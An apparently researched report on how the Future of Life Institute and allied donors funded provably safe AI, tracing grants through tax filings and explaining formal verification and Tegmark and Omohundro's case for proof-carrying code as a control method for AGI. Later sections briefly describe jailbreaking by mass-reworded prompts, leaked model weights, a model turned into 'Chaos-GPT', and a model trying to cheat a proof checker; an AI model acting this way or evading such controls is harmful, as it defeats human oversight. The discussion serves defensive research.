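# The Future of Life Institute and allied donors as funders of provably safe AI

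## Background: the organisations and the idea of a safety proof

Provably safe AI is a proposal for keeping control of powerful AI systems by letting them act only where a machine-checked proof shows that the action meets stated safety requirements. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro gave the idea its best-known form in *Provably safe systems* (2023), subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. The claim that provable safety is the only way to get controllable AGI (the only-path claim, for short) is much stronger than the claim that proofs would help.

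Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and gives grants on AI. He also leads the Beneficial AI Foundation, a smaller nonprofit whose researchers work on provably safe AI. So one of the two people who made the only-path claim also helps fund research on the idea and helps run a body that talks to governments and the public about AI.

### The organisations

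The Future of Life Institute is a US nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all AI. According to the institute's *Our history*, its board members founded it in May 2014 and launched it at MIT. The founders were Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, the Tufts University researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Jaan Tallinn. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a conference biography, describes Tallinn as a founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa. The same five people make up the board today. They also appear in nearly all the tax filings from 2014 to 2024 collected in *Future Of Life Institute*, by the news organisation ProPublica, though the 2020 filing lists only three of them.

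Volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran the Institute at first, according to its *About us* page. It became known for its conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017, the second of which produced a set of principles for AI governance. It also became known for *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons, and for the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems larger than GPT-4. The Institute now divides its work into policy and research, communications, grantmaking, and a "futures" programme on good outcomes from technology. Its *Our people* page lists 38 staff, 20 of them in policy, and no department for technical research, which suggests that any work on proofs happens at grantees and sister organisations.

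Most of the Institute's money comes from an endowment funded by a large donation in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, donors have no say in its decisions, except Tallinn, who is also a board member. Its *Finances* page adds that the board and internal teams set policy positions and that the board has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. This is the Institute's own account of its independence, and it concerns donors and doesn't explain what happens when a board member has his own research programme.

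That programme is based at the Beneficial AI Foundation. Cause IQ's *Beneficial Ai Foundation*, an entry in a database of US nonprofits, lists Tegmark as president and 2023 as the year the foundation was formed, though the foundation's first filing covers 2022. Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) names Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark as co-founders. In an undated job advertisement, Helia described the foundation's core idea as deploying "not untrusted neural networks, but AI-written verified code". Singh's *Lean + AI Safety at the Beneficial AI Foundation*, a notice from May 2025, invited people to work with Tegmark on "provable AI safety via formal verification".

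Steve Omohundro's Beneficial AI Research is a separate organisation with a similar name. The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* calls it a startup. According to his website, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, Omohundro is its founder and chief executive, and he previously worked as a research scientist at Meta and taught computer science at the University of Illinois.

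The Future of Life Foundation is the Institute's affiliate for incubating new organisations and large projects. Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation* dates it to 2022 and lists Aguirre as president and Chita-Tegmark as treasurer. Longterm Wiki's *Future Of Life Foundation* adds Tegmark as a former president and Tallinn as a director, but it takes those roles from a machine-made summary of a ProPublica page, which is weaker evidence than the filing itself. The foundation is also linked to a related school of thought, guaranteed safe AI, through Ben Goldhaber, whose profile at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, *Ben Goldhaber*, lists an affiliation with the foundation and work on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Guaranteed safe AI is a broader family of approaches than Tegmark and Omohundro's. It combines a world model (a mathematical description of the surroundings), a safety specification and a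 verifier to give a quantified guarantee.

Tallinn's own giving goes largely through a separate organisation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund, which describes itself as a "virtual fund", collects applications, has a changing group of independent assessors evaluate them, and passes recommendations to donors. It started in 2019 with Tallinn's money, and in the 2026 round Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is listed with Tallinn as a source of many grants. The funders' priorities guide the assessors but don't bind them. A grant from Tallinn through the fund therefore shows that he paid for a project and that assessors thought it worth funding, but it is weaker evidence that he chose the project himself.

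The overlaps are easier to see side by side.

| Person | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Foundation | Beneficial AI Foundation | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | Co-founder, chair | Former president | Co-founder, president | – |
| Meia Chita-Tegmark | Co-founder, board secretary | Treasurer (2022 filing) | Co-founder | – |
| Anthony Aguirre | Co-founder, president and CEO | President (2022 filing) | – | – |
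| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder, board member | Director | – | Original donor |
| Victoria Krakovna | Co-founder, board member | – | – | – |

The Institute's tax filings for 2023 and 2024 also record a salary to Tegmark from a related organisation, which ProPublica's extract does not name. They record no pay from the Institute.

### Specifications, programs and proofs

A program is a list of instructions that turns inputs into outputs. A formal specification states precisely, in a logical language, what the program must do or must never do. The two are separate texts, so a program can fail to meet its specification. Formal verification means proving, in steps a machine can check, that the program meets it. Each statement in the proof follows by a fixed rule from definitions or earlier statements. A proof checker is a small program that checks whether each step is valid.

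Testing a program means running it on some inputs and checking the results. The Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* draws the usual contrast between tests, which check specific cases, and formal verification, which covers every possible input. The gap is enormous even for tiny programs. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take some 10²² years. A proof avoids this by treating the inputs as symbols, *x* and *y*, and reasoning in a way that holds for all their values.

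The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a research nonprofit, argues that testing AI is crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that whole classes of problems are absent. Unlike proofs, however, tests run the real program on a real machine, so they can catch faults that nobody thought to specify.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If a proof needs thirty steps and there are ten plausible options at each, a blind search faces 10³⁰ possible chains, while someone with the finished proof has only thirty steps to check. Real searches are far from blind, and real proofs run to thousands of steps, but checking is still easier than searching. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and says that a checker can be as short as 300 lines of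 Python.

Searching for a proof takes considerable work. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, described a recent project to verify the "borrow checker" of the Move programming language, the component that enforces rules on how code refers to data. The proof took 27 working days with AI help, and Lean FRO (2026) estimates that it would have taken five to six months without it. The estimated saving is an informed guess, because nobody repeated the project without AI.

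Proof checking is attractive for AI safety because the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. A language model can propose thousands of bad proofs, or even try to cheat, and a sound checker will reject every invalid one. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, which announces a talk by a Beneficial AI Foundation researcher, writes that software can verify proofs from language models "despite their untrusted origin". In a profile on the Institute's website, Tegmark extends the argument to superintelligence. He would trust it to be beneficial only if he could prove that it was, because however clever the system is, "it can't do the impossible".

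The checker still has to be correct. Lean's designers deal with this by keeping the kernel, the part everyone must trust, small. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and run it through a separate checker, so a false proof would get past only if both had a bug.

### A sorting function

Take a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. A natural first attempt at a specification is:

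*For every input list, the output is in order: no number comes before a smaller one.*

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no number that comes before a smaller one. A checker would correctly accept the proof. The fault is in the specification, which doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, a requirement so obvious that the writer forgot to include it.

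The repair is to add a second clause:

*… and the output contains the same items as the input.*

The program that returns an empty list now fails on the input [3], because its output lacks the 3. But if "the same items" means only that the same numbers occur somewhere, a program can turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and still pass. The clause must therefore require each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. The specification then allows only one output for each input, since for any list of whole numbers there is exactly one ordered list with the same counts.

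Here is a program that meets it. The notation `x :: rest` means a list whose first item is `x`, with the other items in `rest`.

```
sort([])        = []
sort(x :: rest) = insert(x, sort(rest))
```

The helper `insert` puts `x` into an already ordered list, just before the first item that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof then goes like this:

1. Inserting `x` keeps an ordered list in order, because everything before `x` is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. It adds one `x` and changes nothing else.
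2. On the empty list, `sort` returns the empty list, which is in order and has the same items.
3. Suppose `sort` is correct on every list of some length *n*. A list of length *n* + 1 has the form `x :: rest`, where `rest` has length *n*. So `sort(rest)` is correct by assumption, and by step 1 inserting `x` gives a correct answer for the longer list.

Correctness at length 0 implies correctness at length 1, which implies correctness at length 2, and so on without end. This method, mathematical induction, lets a few lines of proof cover infinitely many inputs.

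The proof guarantees that the function, as the language defines it, returns the right answer for every list of whole numbers. But on a million numbers in the worst order, the function makes about half a trillion comparisons, and the proof is still valid because the specification sets no limit on running time. In a language that lets functions use the network, a version that also sends a copy of the list to a stranger would meet the same specification, because it returns the same output. The proof doesn't cover the chip or the compiler that translates the program for it. It also doesn't help a user who wanted the customers sorted by date.

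People who build verification tools know the empty-list problem well. The digest *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* covers CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems in which an AI must write a specification in Lean and then a program that provably meets it. To avoid specifications that "allow vacuous solutions", its designers compare each AI-written specification with a hidden reference version. This method requires that someone already has a correct specification.

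Real specifications look much like the sorting one. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026), a slide deck from the Beneficial AI Foundation, shows one for a routine in a cryptography library that stores each large number as five 64-bit pieces. The specification requires the output to equal the input modulo a fixed number *p*, and the output and each of its five pieces to stay within bounds. In the foundation's workflow, humans write the specification, AI agents can write the proof, and Lean checks it. When the AI also writes the program, Tegmark calls it vericoding. The foundation's tools also flag every assumption that a project leaves unproved, including Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, called "sorry".

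A proof may also cover only part of a system. The verification company Cryspen worked on proofs for new encryption code in the messaging app Signal, but these proofs cover only the core of that code. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes verification of the whole app as "still some distance away".

In all of these examples, someone can write down the software's correct behaviour in a few lines. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same kind of assurance for machines that may be cleverer than their makers and that act among people. The questions for this report are what the Institute, its sister bodies and Tallinn have paid for towards that end, whether proof is the only way to get controllable AGI, and whether the money shaped how the public heard about the idea.

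## What the institute and its allies have paid for

Most US charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which gives their income, spending and officers' pay. An attached schedule lists their larger grants to US organisations. These returns are the best evidence of who has paid for work on provably safe AI, but they show only the first recipient of each grant. If that recipient is a charity that passes the money on, the donor's return doesn't show where it went next. The Institute's own grant pages are a better source on what its grants were for, though the pages for 2023 to 2025 list only some of the grants.

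According to these records, the Institute has made very few grants that mention proof or verification, and most of those are only loosely connected to Tegmark and Omohundro's idea. The Beneficial AI Foundation's money is the most clearly tied to that idea, but the foundation's revenue over 2023 and 2024 was $1.99 million, about 1/250 of the value of Buterin's gift to the Institute.

### Musk's $10 million and Buterin's tokens

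The Institute's first big donor was Elon Musk, who committed $10 million in 2015 to research on keeping AI beneficial. That July, the Institute announced grants of about $7 million to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, gives Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project as the sources of the money. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Institute planned to keep the programme's remaining $4 million for the areas that proved most promising. The programme therefore totalled about $11 million, so Open Philanthropy probably contributed about $1 million.

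A second round followed in 2018. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, describes it as part of Musk's original pledge. Neither announcement accounts for the remaining $2 million or so of the programme.

Open Philanthropy's grants database also lists general support for the Institute every year from 2017 to 2020, totaling $626,000. The Institute was still a small charity, receiving $13.5 million in contributions over its first seven years and never more than $3.3 million in one year, according to ProPublica's figures. Musk's money therefore can't have all arrived in a single year.

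In 2021 Buterin gave the Institute a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency whose founders had sent him a large part of the supply. The Institute's return for that year lists non-cash gifts of $665,882,523, according to Intellispect, a database of nonprofit filings. The entry doesn't name donors and may include a few smaller gifts, but almost all of the total must be Buterin's.

That figure is a paper value. Someone who owns a large share of a thinly traded token can't sell it all at the going price, because selling pushes the price down. The Institute reported a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another $90.0 million in 2022. Subtracting the first loss from the paper value leaves about $542 million, and subtracting both leaves about $452 million. The true figure is probably between the two. The returns don't allow a more exact estimate because they don't separate sales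 of tokens from sales of whatever the Institute bought with the proceeds. *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026), a news report on Buterin's later criticism of the Institute, puts the sum at $500 million, which is within that range.

The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* calls Buterin's donation "large and unconditional". If so, he had no formal power to make the Institute spend it on proof research or anything else.

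### Where the endowment went

At the end of 2024 the Institute had total assets of only $6.3 million, but it hadn't spent the rest of Buterin's gift on its own programmes. According to its *Statements of Financial Position*, it granted $372.7 million to charitable organisations in 2022 and lost $150.8 million on its investments. Its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million that year.

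Two of the recipients were sister organisations. The larger was the Lightcone Foundation, set up in Nevada in 2022 to make grants supporting the Future of Life Foundation's mission. Its first return, reproduced by the filings database Siviq, shows $162.6 million from a related organisation. Tegmark was its president, Aguirre its secretary, Chita-Tegmark its treasurer and Tallinn a director. The other, the Future of Life Foundation, received $25,025,000. Siviq's copy of its 2022 return shows that it spent nothing that year and kept the money for research and operations from 2023.

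These two transfers come to $187.6 million, about half of what the Institute gave away in 2022. Kindora, a database for people seeking grants, lists more of the Institute's grants, though it mixes several tax returns together and gets the years wrong. Those grants account for at most another $7 million or so, which leaves around $178 million with no recipient listed in Kindora. The full schedule attached to the Institute's 2022 return should show who received it.

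Some of the money has since returned to the Institute. Kindora lists a grant of $21,050,000 from the Lightcone Foundation to the Institute. The Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* show that it received exactly that amount in donated investments in 2024, out of $21.1 million in total contributions. Lightcone seems to have made a smaller transfer in 2023, when the accounts show that $4,250,000 of the Institute's $4,874,714 in contributions came as investments. The annual report gives that year's income as "about $625,000", which matches the $624,714 left after excluding the investments, and says the endowment covered the rest of the spending. The Institute therefore appears to count money from Lightcone, a legally separate body, as a draw on its own endowment.

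Another part went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which Lightcone paid $10 million in 2022 for a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. Lightcone states in its return that it "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed. The Institute had paid the community foundation $10 million in 2021 for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission", and Kindora lists a later $8.5 million from Lightcone. These three entries total $28.5 million, and none includes a final recipient.

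Payments of this kind may explain a discrepancy in the 2023 figures. The annual report lists 16 grants for that year, which add up to $8.6 million under the heading "amount recommended". The audited accounts show $9.2 million in grants to charities, but $6.5 million of that almost certainly went to Lightcone. Kindora lists a second grant to Lightcone for that amount, which appears in neither Lightcone's 2022 return nor the Institute's grant lists for 2021 and 2024. If the Institute paid it in 2023, it had only $2.7 million left for everyone else and can't have paid all 16 grants itself that year. A donor-advised fund may have paid some of them on the Institute's recommendation.

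This is an inference from sums that don't match, and differences in timing could explain some of the mismatch. If the inference is right, an organisation missing from the Institute's grant schedule may still have received money at the Institute's request.

### The research rounds of 2015 and 2018

The Institute was interested in verification long before Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper. Its *Grantmaking work* page lists "verification, validity, security, and control" among the technical areas that AI safety needs. But verification had a minor place in the first grant round. None of the projects highlighted in the announcement is about formal verification. They cover learning human preferences from behaviour, aligning superintelligent systems with human values, getting AI systems to explain their decisions, economics, autonomous weapons and AI policy.

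André Platzer, Alex Aiken and Ramana Kumar (not the Kumar who wrote the announcement) led verification projects in the round. The announcement doesn't give sums for individual teams, so it doesn't show what share of the $7 million these projects received. The Institute announced 37 teams, but its archive now lists 34 grants in the programme.

The 2018 round is easier to assess, because Conn gives the sum for each of the ten grants. Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University received $250,000 for "Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems", the only title in the list that includes the word "verification". Sadigh described the goal as learning models of people's preferences so that AI systems can work with them safely, which suggests that verification was only part of the project. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received $276,000 for a "formal investigation" of how to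 control a universal AI. Hutter is known for a mathematical theory of an idealised agent, and theorems about that agent don't establish that a particular program meets its specification.

In its call for proposals, the Institute asked for AI that was robust "in the sense that the benefits have some guarantees". So it was already writing about guarantees five years before the only-path claim, but at most an eighth of the money in that round went to verification.

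### Fellowships, Berkeley and computer chips

After Buterin's gift, the Institute announced a multi-year, $25 million programme of research on "AI existential safety", meaning safety from AI that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to the Institute's podcast on the launch, the plan includes fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, which are named after Buterin. In 2023 the new doctoral fellows were Yawen Duan, Caspar Oesterheld and Kayo Yin, and the new postdoctoral fellow was Peter Park. According to the annual report, fellows are to receive tuition, stipends and research funds. The report gives neither sums nor research topics, so readers cannot tell from it how many fellows, if any, work on proofs, or what their fellowships cost.

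The Institute listed a 2023 grant of $481,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that provides free services to university research groups, to support its collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The grant description says the centre's mission is to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". The Siviq copy of the Institute's 2024 return shows a further $365,000 for the same collaboration.

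These grants are the best-documented link between the Institute's money and the language of proof, but they are fairly weak evidence of support for provably safe AI. The centre describes its long-term aim as "provably beneficial" AI, and the money paid for a service organisation to help the centre generally. Neither grant description mentions formal verification, proof checkers or software.

Hardware is closer to the original proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro want provably compliant hardware, designed to run code or take actions only if someone has proved that they meet its rules. Hardware-enabled guarantees are mechanisms built into AI chips that enforce rules about the chips' use or attest to whether users have followed them. The two ideas overlap only in part, because a chip can provide such guarantees without anyone having proved its design correct.

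In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a funding round for a version called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* page says the Institute took part. This is the clearest case of the Institute and Tallinn's fund jointly paying for something close to provable safety. The page gives no sum and doesn't name the projects, and there is no public figure for how the cost was split between the Institute and the fund's other donors.

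The 2024 return also lists a larger payment of $1,452,708 to Mithril Security, a company with an address in France, for "compute security R&D". The payment is in the table of contractors, which is separate from the list of grants, and it made Mithril the Institute's highest-paid contractor that year. The return doesn't link the contract to the hardware round or mention proofs.

Here are all the payments with some documented link to proof, verification or enforceable hardware, apart from the Beneficial AI Foundation's.

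| Year | Recipient | Purpose | Sum | Connection with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Platzer, Aiken and Ramana Kumar | Verification projects | Not in the announcement | Direct |
| 2018 | Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Safe learning and verification | $250,000 | Verification in the title |
| 2018 | Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | Control problem for universal AI | $276,000 | Mathematical theory of agents |
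| From 2021 | Buterin fellows | Technical AI safety | Part of a $25 million programme | Unknown |
| 2023 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI | $481,000 | In the centre's mission |
| 2024 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Same collaboration | $365,000 | In the centre's mission |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund round | Hardware-enabled guarantees | Not published | Related hardware |
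| 2024 | Mithril Security (contract) | Compute security research and development | $1,452,708 | Possibly related hardware |

The Institute's unrestricted grants are hard to classify because recipients can spend them on any of their work. In 2023 the Institute listed $1,858,000 in general support for FAR.AI, the nonprofit that hosts Goldhaber's profile. In 2024 it gave $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose mission is to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Either organisation could spend part of its grant on guaranteed safe AI, but counting the full amounts would probably overstate the Institute's support for proofs.

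### What the Institute paid for instead

The 2023 list is the most technical of the recent ones, with about $4.6 million of its $8.6 million going to organisations that do or support technical safety research. FAR.AI received the largest grant. The next largest was $1.4 million for the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, which was building tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models. Redwood Research, which works on aligning machine-learning systems, received $500,000. The Institute's technical safety funding therefore went mostly to testing and machine-learning approaches, which would be insufficient if the only-path claim is right.

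The other $4 million went largely to governance. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $769,000, and an AI policy programme at Berkeley received $600,000. The Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 for policy work and for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about extreme risks from AI. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* page describes the same recipients but omits the sums.

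By 2024 technical research had nearly disappeared from the grants to US organisations. Twelve recipients shared $6.3 million. The largest payment, $2.5 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, supported the youth campaign group Encode, the journalism organisation Tarbell, the group of former world leaders called the Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project and research on nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists received $750,000 to study how AI affects global risks. The Berkeley collaboration was the only recipient explicitly connected to provable systems, and it received about 6% of the total.

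The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page has eight entries, without amounts. They include an investigative media initiative, a faith-based project in Utah, a project on AI and the family, a fellowship for people starting careers in European AI policy, and online content from the production company HITRECORD. None mentions proof or verification. According to the page, the Institute made many other grants through calls for proposals, and these could have included proof research. But the *Grantmaking work* page, which lists all the Institute's grant programmes, has none devoted to formal verification. The programmes listed include one on nuclear war, with ten grants, and one on AI-driven concentration of power, with thirteen.

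Grants are only part of the Institute's spending. Its marketing and communications costs rose from $961,000 in 2023 to $1.86 million in 2024. In 2024 it also paid $1.1 million to the communications firm Bryson Gillette and $439,000 to the law firm Dentons for strategic and lobbying consulting. These sums are much larger than any payment for verification in its published lists. Most of the Institute's campaigning concerns regulation and the pace of AI development, so the spending is not evidence that the communications work promoted provable safety.

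### The Beneficial AI Foundation's accounts

The Beneficial AI Foundation's returns run from 2022 to 2024. Grantable, another database of funders, gives these figures:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | – | $1,865,000 | $125,000 |
| Spending | $821 | $644,009 | $670,550 |
| Total assets at year end | – | $1,230,297 | $720,808 |

The numbers are consistent. The assets at the end of 2023 plus 2024 revenue, minus 2024 spending, come to about $685,000. This is close to the reported $721,000, and unpaid bills could easily explain the gap. PlainCharity, which draws on the tax authority's master file of charities, lists the same revenue and assets for 2024.

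The foundation raised nearly all its money in one year and then relied mostly on its savings. At the 2024 rate of spending, its assets would have lasted about thirteen months without new donations. Grantable's data, last updated in April 2026, contains no return for 2025. This is a serious gap because the public projects the foundation is best known for, including its verification work on Signal, came after the period these accounts cover, and its budget may have grown a great deal since.

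The foundation gave more than half of what it spent to other organisations. Impala, a fundraising database, lists two recipients over all years, the University of California at Berkeley ($440,300) and Good Ventures Foundation ($314,200). Grants made in 2024 account for $360,300 of this. The remaining $394,200 must date from 2023, since the funder spent only $821 in 2022. That leaves about $560,000 over two years for staff, contractors, computing and everything else.

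The Beneficial AI Foundation's payment to Good Ventures is odd, because Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, is itself a donor and is far richer. Impala gives no purpose for the payment. The Institute also granted Good Ventures $161,865 for an "AI fellowship program supporting promising machine learning researchers". The Beneficial AI Foundation may have been contributing to the same programme, but no listing confirms it. Impala also gives no purpose for the Berkeley money. The university has many AI groups, so its name alone doesn't show that the foundation was paying for proofs.

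This makes it hard to say how much the foundation spent on provably safe AI. It spent at most $1.31 million, its total spending in 2023 and 2024. If neither the Berkeley nor the Good Ventures payments were for proof research, the maximum falls to the $560,000 it spent on its own activities.

The returns show that the foundation didn't pay Tegmark's salary. Siviq's *Max Tegmark*, which collects returns that name him, shows $457,840 beside his name on the foundation's 2024 return, the same sum that the Institute's return gives as his pay from a related organisation. But the foundation spent only about $310,000 that year on anything other than grants, so some third body in the group presumably paid him.

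### Did the Institute fund the foundation?

No grant list for the Institute shows a payment to the Beneficial AI Foundation. How much that proves depends on the year.

The Institute's 2024 return is strong evidence that it made no grant to the foundation that year. The twelve US recipients listed account for every dollar of the Institute's grants to US organisations, and the foundation isn't one of them. The year 2022 hardly matters, because the foundation spent almost nothing and reported no revenue. The important year is 2023, when the foundation took in $1,865,000.

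The record for 2023 is less complete. The foundation isn't among the 16 grants in the annual report or in Kindora's list, but neither is a complete copy of that year's grant schedule. If the Institute gave $6.5 million to Lightcone that year, it had $2.7 million for all other grants. Kindora also lists $2.1 million for Improve the News, which could date from 2022 or 2023. If that was also paid in 2023, the Institute had less than $600,000 left and can't have been the foundation's main donor.

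Indirect funding remains possible. Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022, with Tegmark as its president, and the donor-advised fund could have paid the foundation without either name appearing in the Institute's schedule. The available records don't show who provided the foundation's $1.99 million, and the public copies of its own returns omit donors' names.

The Institute has openly funded the Improve the News Foundation, another nonprofit that its president, Tegmark, leads without pay. It gave the foundation $3.25 million in 2021 for "improved truth-finding tools" and later made grants of $2.95 million and $2.1 million to improve what it called the informational ecosystem. The three grants total $8.3 million, over four times the Beneficial AI Foundation's revenue for 2023 and 2024. According to ProPublica, the Institute reported conflict-of-interest transactions in its 2022 tax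 return, but the site doesn't describe them. In its 2024 return, the Institute stated that its board had identified no conflicts that year.

### How much of the money went to proof

The Beneficial AI Foundation's revenue for 2023 and 2024 equals about 0.4% of the $500 million that Buterin's gift is thought to have raised:

$1,990,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.00398

It is 0.3% of the $665.9 million paper value of Buterin's gift. This percentage only compares sizes, because nothing public shows that any of the gift went to the foundation.

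A more generous count includes everything since 2021 that has a known sum and some connection with proof or secure hardware. The two Berkeley grants, the whole Mithril contract and all of the foundation's spending add up to $3.6 million, or 0.7% of the $500 million gift. The total could be higher because some known programmes, mainly the hardware round and the Buterin fellowships, have unpublished details. It could also rise if the unnamed recipients of other grants were known. Those grants include the $28.5 million paid to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the $178 million left over from 2022, some of which may be held in another endowment. Even if the hardware round and the fellowships had put $10 million into proof research, the total would still be under 3% of the gift.

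## The case that proof is the only path to controllable AGI

Provably safe AI is a very ambitious plan that received little of the money. Tegmark and Omohundro want humanity to rebuild its most dangerous machines, and the computers that run AI, so that none can act without a proof that the action meets the rules. They trace the plan to a 2018 talk by Tegmark, a 2013 paper by Omohundro and a talk Omohundro gave at MIT in May 2023. They set it out in full that September, in a paper they call a manifesto.

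### Planning for an adversary

Much AI safety research at the time was about alignment, by which Tegmark and Omohundro mean fine-tuning neural networks so that their behaviour fits human preferences better. Leading companies did this with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which builds a model of what people prefer and uses it to adjust the network. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this valuable but inadequate. In *Provably Safe AGI*, the abstract of his MIT talk, Omohundro (2023) had already called such methods too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees.

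The objection to relying on tuning comes from what security engineers call the security mindset. They plan for an intelligent opponent who searches for weaknesses, not just for natural hazards such as wind on a bridge. Suppose a tuned model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000. An ordinary user will probably never see it fail. But an attacker with a script can send 50,000 differently worded requests, and if each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one works is above 99%. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical paper which similarly concludes that tuning isn't safe against people who craft prompts to bring out bad behaviour if it only makes that behaviour rarer.

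Attackers may also have the model itself. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, someone leaked its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) within a week. An anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT", whose stated goal was to destroy humanity. However careful the leading companies are, people with bad intentions can run open models on any hardware they can get. The paper also predicts that every AGI will be able to hack systems as well as the best human hackers.

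Tegmark and Omohundro look for limits that even a superintelligent adversary can't overcome. A superintelligence can't find two even numbers with an odd sum or produce a valid proof of a false statement. In a December 2023 talk, Tegmark said that against such an adversary "trying is not enough". He wanted proof that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, a stronger standard than persuading a judge. In October 2023, Omohundro told readers on the forum LessWrong that mathematical proof and the laws of physics are the only two absolute guarantees people have.

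An AGI's computations are dangerous to people only when they lead to harmful actions, so Tegmark and Omohundro want safety built into the AI's surroundings as well as into the AI. Much of their plan therefore concerns chips, drones and laboratory machines. A machine that requires a proof before it acts gives the same protection whether the AI that wrote the proof is friendly, hostile or impossible to understand.

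### From discovery to proof-carrying code

The construction has three steps:

1. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI rewrites them as proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification.
3. Under a global industry standard, powerful hardware and operating systems run only code whose proof shows that it meets a specification suited to the risk.

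George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis. Its original uses were modest, such as proving type safety, which rules out errors like treating text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro think machine learning now makes much more ambitious uses feasible, because AI can find proofs too complex for people to write.

Somebody has to discover the algorithm, specify what the code must do, write the code and prove that it meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure that it covers every property they want. AI can do the rest, but it must not write the proof checker. People then have to understand only the specification and a few hundred lines of checker, not the code or the proof.

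"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (2023) describes writing the code and proving it correct as the hard parts. Building seL4, the core of an operating system, and proving its properties had taken "gargantuan effort". Rebuilding a society's infrastructure this way would require AI to do such work quickly and on a huge scale.

One of their two reasons for optimism was the trend in theorem proving. In 2020 a system from OpenAI proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a library of machine-checked mathematics, and in 2022 a system from Meta proved 82.6%. The trend continued after their paper. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2025 the AI system Seed-Prover had proved 78.1% of a collection of past mathematics olympiad problems.

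The other reason was that provers can break a proof into parts. Suppose that writing a proof takes 2*n* choices with two options each, so a blind search faces 2²ⁿ candidates. If the prover first finds a good halfway point, it can search for two proofs of half the length, which takes only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates. For *n* = 30, that reduces about 10¹⁸ candidates to about two billion. The saving depends on finding the halfway point, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at this. Programmers already do something similar when they split a large program into small functions and have an informal argument for why each one is correct.

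Specifications are a different problem, since nobody knows how to write "don't drive humanity extinct" in a logical language. The paper proposes starting with things that are easier to specify and still worth having, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials, blockchains that an AI can't rob, private messages that it can't read and power grids that it can't hack. The paper notes that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000".

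On LessWrong, Omohundro listed properties that should have to be proven for all software, such as never reading memory outside its bounds, never exposing private information and never getting stuck in an endless loop. He believes such coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, though people will eventually want much finer ones. Several readers doubted that anyone could specify even a ban on helping terrorists.

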